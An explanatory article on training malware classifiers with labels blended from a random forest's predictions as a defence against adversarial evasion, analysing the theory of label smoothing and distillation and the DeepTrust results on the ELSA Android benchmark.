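# Label smoothing with a second model's predictions as a defence against adversarial evasion

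## What are evasion attacks, and what is label smoothing with a second model?

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, without changing the classifier or its training data. Label smoothing with a second model is a way of training classifiers that might make such attacks harder. The classifier learns from labels that mix the true answer with a probability from another classifier, rather than from the usual labels of exactly 0 or 1. The most direct test of the idea comes from Android malware detection.

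### Slipping an app past a detector

In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) built a detector that represents each app as a list of up to 1,461,078 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a given permission, calls a given system function or contains a given network address. Nearly all the entries are 0 for any one app. The detector computes a score between 0 and 1 from this list and flags the app as malicious if the score is 0.5 or more.

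Suppose a detector gives a malicious app a score of 0.93, and the attacker wants to bring it below 0.5 without breaking the app. In the benchmark that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues used, the simulated attacker may change at most 25, 50 or 100 features, depending on the test. The attacker can add some kinds of feature but not remove them, since removing a permission that the app needs would break it. The attack is a genetic algorithm. It starts with a set of candidate changes, taken from features that occur in harmless apps, and gets the detector's score for each altered version. It keeps the low-scoring candidates, swaps some changes between them and adds random new ones, then repeats the cycle until a version scores below 0.5 and passes as harmless. The attack changes only the list of features, so a list that evades the detector may not correspond to any working app that someone could build.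 The benchmark has a separate track in which the attack modifies real app files.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs that score exactly 0.5, and an evasion attack changes an input so that it crosses this boundary. To produce the score, the network computes a raw number, the logit z, and converts it into a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives 0.5, and the score of 0.93 corresponds to a logit of about 2.6. A classifier with many classes computes one logit for each class and converts them together with the softmax function. A network can have very large logits without being harder to fool. Multiplying every logit by ten raises the score of 0.93 to almost 1, but the boundary stays in the same place, so the same changes to the app still cross it.

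A detector's true positive rate is the share of malicious apps it detects, and its false positive rate is the share of benign apps it wrongly flags. The benchmark's test set for this attack holds 1,250 malicious and 5,000 benign apps, and its rules exclude any detector that wrongly flags more than 1% of the benign apps, or 50 of them. Lowering the detection threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign apps, so a true positive rate under attack is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. Research on images, where most of the theory comes from, usually reports robust accuracy instead, which is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

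### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has the whole model, including its weights, can calculate which changes lower the score fastest. This is usually called a white-box attack. An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the scores has to find changes that lower the score by trial and error, as the genetic algorithm does. Many papers call this a black-box attack, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues call their attacker grey-box because it also knows the feature list and how the detector turns a score into a verdict. It can query the detector without limit.

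An attacker can also train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and send those inputs to the real target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because different models often make the same mistakes on the same altered inputs. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), 800 queries were enough to train substitutes for commercial classifiers from Amazon and Google. Inputs built on the substitutes then fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94% of the time. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, uses different names for the attack settings (perfect, limited and zero knowledge) and includes substitutes under both limited and zero knowledge.

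*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) strictly defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the agreed limits on what an attack may do. By this definition, an off-the-shelf attack is not adaptive, even if the attacker has full access to the model's weights.

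*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used adaptive attacks to get around all thirteen defences it examined, which came from leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had included attacks they called adaptive, but such papers commonly reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence. One of the thirteen defences replaced part of the network with a function that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then make the output change abruptly. This is an example of gradient masking, because it ruins the gradients that many attacks follow but doesn't remove the nearby inputs that fool the model. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences.

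### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

The gradient, for an attacker, is a list with one number per input feature, giving how fast the model's loss (its error against the correct label) rises as that feature increases. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, uses it once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined the altered input as

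x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

so that every pixel of an image moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Their explanation of why this works is that the small changes add up. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts its output by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input has moved far. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, one network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong.

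Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the input back into the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

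Whoever runs PGD still has to choose settings such as the step size, and a bad step size makes a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune. It consists of two versions of PGD that set their own step size, another gradient attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores. They tested it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. AutoAttack has since become the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defences by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test, which is appropriate because a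 fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a defence that its designers never saw.

Adversarial training defends a model by training it on inputs altered by these attacks, with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and FGSM-altered images equal weight in training, and the error on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues described the aim as finding the weights that minimise the highest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted change. With PGD as the attacker, their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had 46% robust accuracy. Android features are 0 or 1 and cannot change by a small ε, so Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues adapted the method to switch a limited number of features on or off, in some versions choosing those with the largest gradients.

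### The blended label

Adversarial training changes the inputs and keeps the labels. Label smoothing does the reverse. A hard label gives all the probability to one class: 1 for a malicious app, 0 for a benign one. A soft label spreads it, for example 0.86 malicious and 0.14 benign. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues compute their soft labels by the formula

y_s = (1 − λ)y + λf_s(x)

where x is the app, y is its hard label and f_s(x) is the probability of malice according to a secondary model. The mixing weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the label comes from that model. In their case it is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote.

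If the forest gives a malicious app a 0.30 probability of being malicious and λ is 0.2, the blended label is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.86. The network then trains towards 0.86 for this app instead of 1. The forest is not used after training. The table shows the blended labels for four invented apps at the same λ, alongside those from ordinary (uniform) label smoothing, which mixes in equal probabilities for all classes instead of a second model's predictions.

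| App | Hard label | Forest's probability | Uniform smoothing | Blended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, typical | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Malicious, unusual | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Benign, typical | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Benign, suspicious | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Uniform smoothing softens every label by the same amount. Blending leaves the labels of typical apps almost hard, and it softens a label more than uniform smoothing does only where the forest's prediction is on the wrong side of 0.5, as with the unusual malicious app. At λ = 0 the labels don't change, and at λ = 1 the network trains to copy the forest, including its mistakes. When λ is below 0.5, the blended label stays on the correct side of 0.5 however wrong the forest is.

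### Its two ancestors

Szegedy and colleagues introduced uniform label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), a paper about recognising objects in photographs. Their label was (1 − λ) × the hard label + λ/K, where K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and λ at 0.1, the correct class gets 0.9001 and each of the others gets 0.0001. Under a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows, so training keeps widening it. They expected this overconfidence to hurt accuracy on new images. Smoothing cut the error by about 0.2 percentage points.

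Label smoothing was proposed for other purposes before researchers treated it as a defence. For example, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) lists it among the defences in a software library because it might reduce the gradients that an attacker could exploit. This aim is modest, because smaller gradients can hinder an attacker who follows them even if the model's decision boundary stays in the same place.

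Szegedy and colleagues also required the distribution they mixed in to be independent of the individual training example. The blended label drops that condition, as does knowledge distillation, the other method it draws on. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to transfer what a large model, or a group of models, had learned to a small one that needs less computation to run. They trained the small model on the large one's probabilities. A good network may give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot, and the ratios between such probabilities carry information that a hard label lacks. To bring out this information, Hinton and colleagues divided the logits by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities; a higher temperature gives softer labels. On handwritten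 digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained on hard labels and 74 when it also had to match the soft ones, compared with 67 for the large network.

With only two classes, much of that extra information disappears. If the forest gives an app a 0.30 probability of being malicious, it must give 0.70 for benign. Each app has only one wrong class, so there are no ratios among wrong answers to learn from. The forest's probabilities then only measure how clear-cut each app is for a different kind of model.

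Hinton and colleagues did consider using the correct labels to modify the soft ones, which is close to what the blending formula does. They got better results by keeping two losses, one against the soft labels at a high temperature and one against the hard labels at a temperature of 1, and taking a weighted average. When both use a temperature of 1 the two routes are the same, as *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is linear in the label, so for a network that outputs probabilities p,

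H(y_s, p) = (1 − λ)H(y, p) + λH(f_s, p).

Training on a blended label is therefore distillation at temperature 1, with λ as the weight on the secondary model. Uniform smoothing is the case where the secondary model gives every class the same probability for every input.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues compare their method to distillation, but note that their secondary model is simpler than the network it helps to train and that the network takes on only part of what the secondary model learned. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) had already proposed a version of distillation for security, called defensive distillation, which later attacks broke.

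### Why the authors expected it to help

They justify this by arguing that hard labels strictly separate the classes, which produces sharp decision boundaries that become brittle when features are sparse and training data scarce. Their own training set fits this description. It has 75,000 apps, nine benign for each malicious one, so roughly 7,500 examples of malware have to cover a space of almost 1.5 million features. Examples in such a space lie far apart, and most of it has little data to determine where the boundary should run. Blended labels turn the task into predicting a degree of maliciousness, and the forest supplies what they call "fuzziness". This argument supports soft labels in general, but it gives no particular reason to prefer a forest's probabilities to a uniform mix.

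DeepTrust passes each app through a sequence of networks that are meant to represent apps differently internally, so that changes that fool one network would not also fool the next. Training some of the networks on blended labels was also one way to create these differences. For that purpose, a network need not be much more robust on its own.

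## What does a blended label change in training and at the decision boundary?

Blended labels make a detector more robust only if they move the decision boundary away from malicious apps, so that an attacker has to change more features to cross it. With two classes, the loss is simple enough that we can calculate when this happens.

### Where each score settles

For a detector that gives an app the score p, the cross-entropy loss against a label y_s is

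H(y_s, p) = −y_s log p − (1 − y_s) log(1 − p).

The label appears in the loss only in the weights on the two logarithms, so the loss on a blended label is (1 − λ) times the ordinary loss plus λ times the distillation loss.

The slope of the loss with respect to the logit z is p − y_s, the predicted score minus the label. With a hard label of 1, this slope is negative at every score, so training always pushes the logit up. With a blended label of 0.86, the slope is zero at p = 0.86, and training pushes the logit back down above that score. If a malicious app scores 0.93, training with the hard label pushes its logit up, while training with the blended label pushes it down equally strongly.

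The logit at which the pushing stops is ln(y_s / (1 − y_s)). At λ = 0.2, three apps work out as follows.

| App | Forest's probability | Blended label | Target logit | Target logit, uniform smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.9 | 0.98 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Malicious | 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Benign | 0.4 | 0.08 | −2.4 | −2.2 |

Each app's score would reach its target if the network could fit the apps separately. But one set of weights has to fit all 75,000 apps, so the actual scores only tend towards their targets.

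### A penalty on large logits

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, prove that every form of label smoothing amounts to the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the gaps between logits. Their Theorem 1 covers any number of classes. Write y for the hard label as a list, with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, q for the probabilities mixed into it, and z for the list of logits. Then, for each training example,

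smoothed loss = ordinary loss + λ(y − q) · z,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The proof is short. The logarithm of a class's probability equals its logit minus a quantity that is the same for all classes. The entries of y add up to 1, and so do those of q, so this common quantity cancels.

For a detector with a single logit, the theorem becomes

H(y_s, p) = H(y, p) + λ(y − f_s(x))z.

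At λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.02z for the malicious app that the forest scores 0.9 and 0.14z for the one it scores 0.3. For the benign app it is −0.08z, which is positive when z is negative, as a benign app's logit should be. Uniform smoothing would give all three apps a penalty of 0.10 per unit of logit. With blended labels, the penalty on confidence therefore varies by app and increases with the distance between the forest's probability and the hard label.

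Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, derive the same penalty for uniform smoothing and explain why the logits stay in a limited range. Widening the gap between the correct logit and the others lowers the ordinary loss, but by less and less as the gap grows. The penalty rises by the same amount for each unit of gap, so at some width the two effects cancel. With ten classes and λ at 0.1, they cancel at a gap of ln 91, or about 4.5. In their experiments, logits ran from about −5 to 15 under hard labels, from −0.55 to 4.5 at λ = 0.1, and from −0.30 to 2.2 at λ = 0.5.

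### How the boundary can move although no label crosses it

If λ is at most 0.5, no blended label crosses 0.5, because a malicious app's label is at least 1 − λ and a benign app's is at most λ.

This holds for an unweighted loss. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues weighted theirs because only one training app in ten is malicious, and in their final detector the malicious class had a weight of 8.5. If that weight multiplies the y_s log p term, as is usual, the target score becomes 8.5y_s / (8.5y_s + 1 − y_s), which passes 0.5 once the label exceeds 1/9.5, or about 0.105. At λ = 0.5, the value they used for the main network in that detector, a benign app would have a target on the malicious side whenever the forest scored it above 0.21, which would increase false positives.

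Even without class weights, the boundary can move. A network gives the same score to all apps that share a feature list, and some of them may be malicious and others benign. Let η(x) be the true probability that an app with the features x is malicious. The hard labels of such apps average η(x), so their blended labels average

(1 − λ)η(x) + λf_s(x).

The loss is linear in the label, so its average over these apps equals the loss against their average label. That loss is lowest when p equals the average label, which is the score an unrestricted network would learn from unlimited data.

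Suppose ten apps have the same features, three of them are malicious, and the forest gives each app a score of 0.8. At λ = 0.4, the malicious apps have the label 0.92 and the benign ones 0.32. Each label is on the correct side of the boundary, but the average is 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.50, which puts the group exactly on the boundary. Hard labels would have given the group a score of 0.30, which is clearly benign.

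In general, the decision boundary is where the ideal score equals 0.5, at η = (0.5 − λf_s) / (1 − λ). Each entry in the table is the true probability of malice at which the verdict changes.

| Mixing weight λ | Forest's probability 0.2 | Forest's probability 0.5 | Forest's probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

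Uniform smoothing with two classes corresponds to the middle column. It pulls every ideal score towards 0.5 but never past it, and the boundary stays at η = 0.5 for any λ below 1.

If two numbers are on the same side of 0.5, so is their weighted average. Blending in the forest's predictions can therefore change the most accurate verdict only where the forest disagrees with it. With unlimited data, blending could lower accuracy on unaltered apps but not raise it, so any gain in accuracy must come from its effect when data is limited.

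Blending can affect robustness because the forest's predictions influence which feature lists the network scores below 0.5, and an attacker looks for such lists. If an altered app still gets 0.8 from the forest, a network trained at λ = 0.4 should flag it unless η has fallen below 0.30. If the alterations lower the forest's score to 0.2, the network should clear the app even when η is 0.65. Whether blending helps against evasion therefore depends on how the forest's probability changes when attackers add features.

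### Why smaller logits don't imply robustness

Since smoothing reliably shrinks logits, it is tempting to take small logits as a sign of robustness. Goibert and Dohmatob do this in one of their arguments. Suppose an attacker may change every input by up to ε. To a first approximation, the gap between the correct logit and a wrong one then falls by ε times S, where S is the sum of the absolute slopes of that gap with respect to the inputs. The attack succeeds once

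ε ≥ (logit gap) / S.

They write this condition with 1 in place of the logit gap and conclude that smoothing makes models more robust, at least against gradient attacks, because it reduces the slopes. But smoothing also reduces the gap. If it multiplies every logit by the same factor, the factor cancels and the attacker needs the same ε as before.

The same cancellation applies to Android features. If a malicious app has a logit of 4 and each feature the attacker adds lowers it by 0.3, the fourteenth addition brings the score below 0.5. Halving all the logits lowers the starting logit to 2 and the effect of each addition to 0.15, so the attacker still needs fourteen. A calculation with 1 in the numerator instead of the logit would wrongly show an improvement from four additions to seven.

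Blended labels can move the decision boundary because they don't shrink all logits by the same factor. Two malicious apps, for example, have target logits of 3.9 and 1.8. But you can't tell from the size of the logits which way the boundary has moved. If an app's logit falls while its slopes stay the same, the app is easier to push across the boundary.

Rescaling a model's logits can also hinder an attack without moving the boundary. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes dividing a trained model's logits by a temperature far below 1, which makes the model extremely overconfident and can disrupt an attacker's search. The verdicts stay the same because the order of the logits doesn't change. Rescaling should matter less to the genetic algorithm in the Android benchmark, which selects candidates by comparing their scores. The lower of two scores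 remains lower after rescaling, unless both are so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to the same number.

### Does smoothing push the boundary into empty regions?

Goibert and Dohmatob also argue that the smoothed loss penalizes both overconfident points and badly misclassified ones more heavily. They say this forces the decision boundary into regions with few data points, where it is further from both classes.

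The claim about misclassified points conflicts with the paper's theorem when the labels are uniform or blended. The penalty is negative when the wrong class has the larger logit, so a badly misclassified point has a lower loss than it would under a hard label. For example, a malicious app with a logit of −5 has a loss of 5.01 under a hard label and 4.51 under a label of 0.9.

Their worked example has two equally common classes. Each feature follows a normal distribution whose mean has opposite signs in the two classes. In the two-feature case, the first feature has means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has means of ±0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, with weights w_1 and w_2, and picks the class by the sign of the sum. The most accurate classifier, which they call the Bayes classifier, gives both features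 equal weight.

The second feature is a poor one to rely on under attack. Its class averages are only 0.5 apart, so an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.5 can make one class look like the other on that feature. Goibert and Dohmatob give the robust accuracy as

Φ( (w · μ − ε(|w_1| + |w_2|)) / √(w_1²σ_1² + w_2²σ_2²) ),

where μ holds the means for one class, σ_1 and σ_2 are the standard deviations, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. Putting ε = 0.5 into this formula gives the following.

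| Weights | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the Bayes classifier | 87% | 59% |
| (4, 1) | 85% | 67% |

The weights (4, 1) put the boundary at a right angle to the line joining the two class centres. Goibert and Dohmatob point out that it then passes through a region where the data are sparser. This improvement is real because it comes from the boundary's direction. The argument about scale also holds in the formula, since multiplying both weights by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by ten and leaves robust accuracy unchanged.

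The evidence that smoothing produces this better boundary is much weaker. Goibert and Dohmatob trained linear classifiers with a variant they call adversarial label smoothing, which moves a share λ of the label to the class with the lowest current logit. With 10 and with 100 features, these classifiers beat the Bayes classifier under attack, especially at small λ, and lost little accuracy without an attack. Goibert and Dohmatob had no formula for the weights that training would produce, and took them from the experiment instead.

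The ideal weights point in the same direction as the Bayes weights under hard labels, uniform smoothing and adversarial smoothing. Let m be the classifier's total, with its sign reversed for one class so that m is positive whenever the verdict is right. In this example m is normally distributed, and under all three kinds of label the loss is a convex function of m alone (its curve bends upwards). Among weights that give m the same average, the average loss is therefore lowest for those that make m vary least. Those weights are proportional to μ_j / σ_j² for each feature j, as the Bayes weights are.

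With unlimited data and complete training, all three methods therefore produce the Bayes boundary and differ only in the scale of the weights. The tilt that Goibert and Dohmatob measured must have come from limited data or unfinished training. The advantage was clearest where they smoothed least, which fits this explanation. They also report gains for smoothing in attack experiments on images, but those gains need a different explanation.

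Unlike uniform smoothing, a second model can tilt the ideal boundary in this example. Suppose the second model uses only the first feature and gives the correct probabilities given that feature. At λ = 0.2, the blended boundary near the centre of the data then corresponds to weights of (1, 0.8) instead of (1, 1). A straight boundary with those weights would have a robust accuracy of 61% against the same attack, compared with 59% for the Bayes classifier. A second model that used only the fragile feature would tilt the boundary the other way.

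### When a second model gives better targets than uniform smoothing

The argument for blending labels when data is scarce comes from distillation theory. In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) treat the secondary model's predictions as estimates of the true class probabilities. If the true probability η of label 1 is 0.7 for some kind of app, a hard label is a random draw that equals 1 with that probability. Training on 0.7 instead gives the same average loss without the noise of the draw. The paper proves that the training loss then varies less from one training set to another, except where the label was already certain or the model's loss is the same for every possible label.

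On artificial data with ten features, where the true probabilities η were known exactly, a linear model trained on η was clearly more accurate than one trained on hard labels when there were few training examples. The advantage shrank as the training set grew towards 500 examples.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for Android apps, and an imperfect secondary model adds its own error. Menon and colleagues bound the squared difference between the loss measured in training and the loss on the whole population by two terms. One is a variance that is inversely proportional to the number of examples. The other depends on the distance between the secondary model's probabilities and the true ones, and more training data for the student doesn't reduce it. Menon and colleagues describe uniform smoothing as a similar trade-off, which biases the labels but makes them less variable.

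For a single blended label, the exchange is easy to write down. If q is the probability mixed in, and q doesn't depend on the app's own label, the expected squared distance between the label and η is

λ²(q − η)² + (1 − λ)²η(1 − η).

The second term does not depend on the source of q, so a forest gives better targets than uniform smoothing exactly where its probability is closer to η than 0.5 is. The table gives the expected squared distance at λ = 0.2 for an app that is malicious with probability 0.9 and for one that is certainly malicious.

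| Label | η = 0.9 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.090 | 0 |
| Uniform smoothing | 0.064 | 0.010 |
| Blended, forest's probability 0.85 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Blended, forest's probability 0.30 | 0.072 | 0.020 |

Even a poor forest improves on the hard label when the true label is uncertain, but any smoothing makes the target worse when the label is certain, because there is no noise to remove. With almost 1.5 million features, few apps are likely to share a feature list, so most labels are probably close to certain. If so, blending would have less noise to remove than in Menon and colleagues' artificial data.

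A secondary model can also be accurate and still have bad probabilities. Menon and colleagues built secondary models that all predicted the same classes but with probabilities distorted to different degrees, and the students trained on undistorted probabilities did best. In another experiment, they trained image networks of increasing depth on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and used each to train the same small network. The deeper networks were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer network produced the best student.

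The same pattern held for single decision trees. Deeper trees can follow the true probabilities more closely but vary more from sample to sample. On the test problem, trees of depth 6 had the best probabilities and produced the best students. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) likewise found that secondary models closer to the true probabilities made the student's training less variable and raised its accuracy. These results all concern accuracy on unaltered inputs, not resistance to attack.

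Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues chose their forest by its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 measures verdicts, so a forest can score well even if its probabilities are poor. They also tuned the weight the forest gives to malicious apps, which shifts its probabilities directly. With a weight of 9, for example, a group of apps in which one in ten is malicious gets a probability of 0.5.

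### Scoring apps that the forest has already seen

The formula for the squared distance assumes that the forest's probability for an app doesn't depend on that app's own label. This assumption fails if the forest was trained on the same apps it is scoring.

Each tree in a forest scores an app by sorting it into a leaf, a small group of training apps with similar features, and returning the share of that group that is malicious. The forest averages these shares. According to *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018), people often grow classification trees until a leaf can hold a single training example. A tree trained on an app then usually returns that app's label.

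Each tree trains on a random sample of the data that leaves out about 37% of the examples, as *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (2026) explains. About 63% of the trees have therefore trained on any given app and return its hard label, and only the other 37% predict its label without having trained on it. If fully grown trees that had not trained on an unusual malicious app would give it 0.30, the whole forest gives it about 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.30 = 0.74. At λ = 0.2, using the whole forest instead of only those trees raises the blended label from 0.86 to 0.95 and the target logit from 1.8 to 2.9.

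Substituting this into the blending formula gives an effective mixing weight of only 0.37λ, so a researcher who sets λ to 0.2 is in effect training at 0.07. The malicious app's probability also cannot fall below about 0.63, so the forest almost never appears wrong on its training data, and blending loses most of the information about which apps are unusual.

Studies in other fields show how much a model's performance can differ between seen and unseen data. In *Smoking Gun or Circumstantial Evidence?*, which used forests to rank genetic variants by risk, a forest with single-example leaves had an AUC of 0.998 on its training data and 0.687 on test data. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.) Requiring each leaf to hold at least 10% of the sample solved the problem. In simulations for *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability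 estimation*, Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues found that near-perfect training AUCs often did little harm to the ranking of new cases. But their results still went against the common advice to grow trees fully when estimating probabilities.

The simplest remedy is to score each training app using only the trees that were not trained on it, which needs no additional training. Another is to split the data in two, train a forest on each part, and use it to score the apps in the other part. Large leaves also reduce the problem, since each app in a leaf of 51 contributes only about 2% of the probability, but they add bias because they average over apps that differ more from each other.

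Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues searched over minimum leaf sizes from 1 to 501, but do not say whether their forest scored the same apps it was trained on. If it did and the leaves were small, the blended labels were much closer to hard labels than one would expect from the stated λ.

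## Does it make a malware detector harder to evade?

In the only direct test so far, blended labels helped a small network somewhat against weak attacks and made almost no difference against strong ones. When the attacker could change 25 features per app, a network trained at λ = 0.2 detected 20.6% of the malware, compared with 15.3% for an otherwise identical network trained on hard labels. With 100 changes, they detected 5.8% and 5.2%. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues ran this test on the benchmark of a competition that their full system, DeepTrust, won. DeepTrust did much better than either network, but it combines blended labels with several other defences.

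### The benchmark and its attack

The benchmark comes from ELSA (European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI), an EU research project. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues at the University of Cagliari organised the competition as part of the SaTML conference on secure machine learning in April 2025. ELLIS's announcement, *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, lists three tracks. Two cover attacks on feature lists and on real app files, and the third tests how well detectors cope as apps change naturally over time.

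The training apps date from 2017 to 2019 and the test apps from January 2020 to June 2022, so a detector has to handle newer software as well as attacks. The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus programs. ELSA counted an app as malicious if at least ten programs flagged it and as benign if none did, and excluded the rest. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many borderline apps, for which a graded label would probably be most informative.

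For attacks on the feature list, the winner is the detector that catches the most malware after 100 changes while staying within the 1% limit on false positives. Contestants ran the organisers' attack code themselves. Its genetic search stops after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not it has succeeded, so a longer or better search might find evading versions of some apps that stayed detected. The detection rates below are therefore upper limits on the rates against a stronger attacker.

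Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, explain why adding harmless features works so well against this kind of detector. The first layer of the network has a set of weights for each feature and sums the weights of all the features present in an app. The weights of harmless features can therefore cancel those of malicious features that are still present. Blended labels change the values of the weights, but the network still sums them in the same way.

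### Blended labels against hard labels

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. They trained it on 80% of the training apps, for ten passes through the data, and used the other 20% to choose the best version of the weights. Every network in the comparison had the same architecture, training settings and starting weights. The network with blended labels differed from the ordinary one only in its labels, which were blended with a random forest's predictions using λ = 0.2.

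The test set holds 1,250 malicious apps, so the published percentages convert to whole numbers.

| Changes allowed | Detected, hard labels | Detected, λ = 0.2 | Gain in apps | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 943 (75.4%) | 967 (77.4%) | 24 | 21 |
| 25 | 191 (15.3%) | 257 (20.6%) | 66 | 19 |
| 50 | 142 (11.4%) | 180 (14.4%) | 38 | 17 |
| 100 | 65 (5.2%) | 72 (5.8%) | 7 | 11 |

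The last column gives the standard error of the gain, an estimate of how much the gain would typically vary with a different sample of 1,250 malicious apps. At 25 changes, the gain is about 3.5 times its standard error, so the choice of apps is unlikely to explain it. At 50 changes, the ratio is 2.3. At 100 changes, and without an attack, the gain is about the size expected from chance alone.

These errors are rough because they assume the two networks were tested on separate samples. Both were tested on the same apps and probably caught many of the same ones, in which case the true errors are smaller. An exact calculation would need each network's classification of each app.

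The gain at 25 changes is also modest when measured by the attack's success rate. The attack got 80% of previously detected malware past the hard-label network and 73% past the network with blended labels. False alarms rose only slightly, from 19 to 23 of the 5,000 benign apps.

### Could the gain be luck?

The standard errors measure only the uncertainty from the choice of test apps. Retraining with a different random seed would also change the result, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report one run of each network. Both networks started from the same weights, which makes the comparison fairer, but different starting weights might have given a different gain.

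Herzog and colleagues trained each of their detectors five times, which gives some idea of how much results vary between runs. One was a similar network, with two hidden layers of 200 units and 10,000 features of the same kind. They measured the share of its detected malware that each of five attacks got past it. The standard deviation between runs was 3.4 percentage points for one attack, 2.6 for another, and 1 or less for the other three, two of which almost always succeeded. For another of their networks, the standard deviation reached 18 points.

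By the same measure, blended labels gain 6.3 points at 25 changes. If each result varied by 3.4 points between runs, the gap between two single runs would vary by about 4.8 points (3.4 × √2), and 6.3 could easily be luck, but if each varied by only 1 point, luck would be unlikely to explain it. The apps and attacks were different, so neither figure applies directly. Training both networks with five or ten seeds would settle the question.

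The choice of λ may also have made the result look better than it is. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tried several values on the same test apps and selected 0.2 as one of the best. Selecting a value this way tends to exaggerate its advantage, because some of that advantage is often luck on those particular apps.

### What the forest contributed

The network can't have copied its robustness from the forest, because the forest was easier to evade. When Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested a random forest on its own, it detected 54.4% of the unaltered malware, 5.3% after 25 changes and 2.5% after 100. Even the network with hard labels did better than the forest at every level. They don't say whether this forest also supplied the labels, but they tuned the one that did in the same way.

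This result does not rule out a more indirect contribution. The attacks on the forest and the network each followed the scores of the model they targeted, so changes that fool the network might leave the forest's score high. In that case, the blended labels would push the network's boundary in the right direction. Running the forest on the altered apps that evaded the hard-label network would test this, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues don't report doing so.

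They also didn't train a network with uniform smoothing at the same λ, so we can't tell whether the forest's predictions about individual apps mattered or whether any softening of the labels would have done as well. This matters in practice too, because tuning and training the forest takes more work than uniform smoothing.

Blended labels changed the network only slightly. On the apps held out from training, its logits had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the hard-label network. Correlation ignores scale, so shrinking every logit by the same factor would have given exactly 1. The high correlation is what we would expect if smoothing mostly made the logits smaller, which by itself doesn't move the decision boundary.

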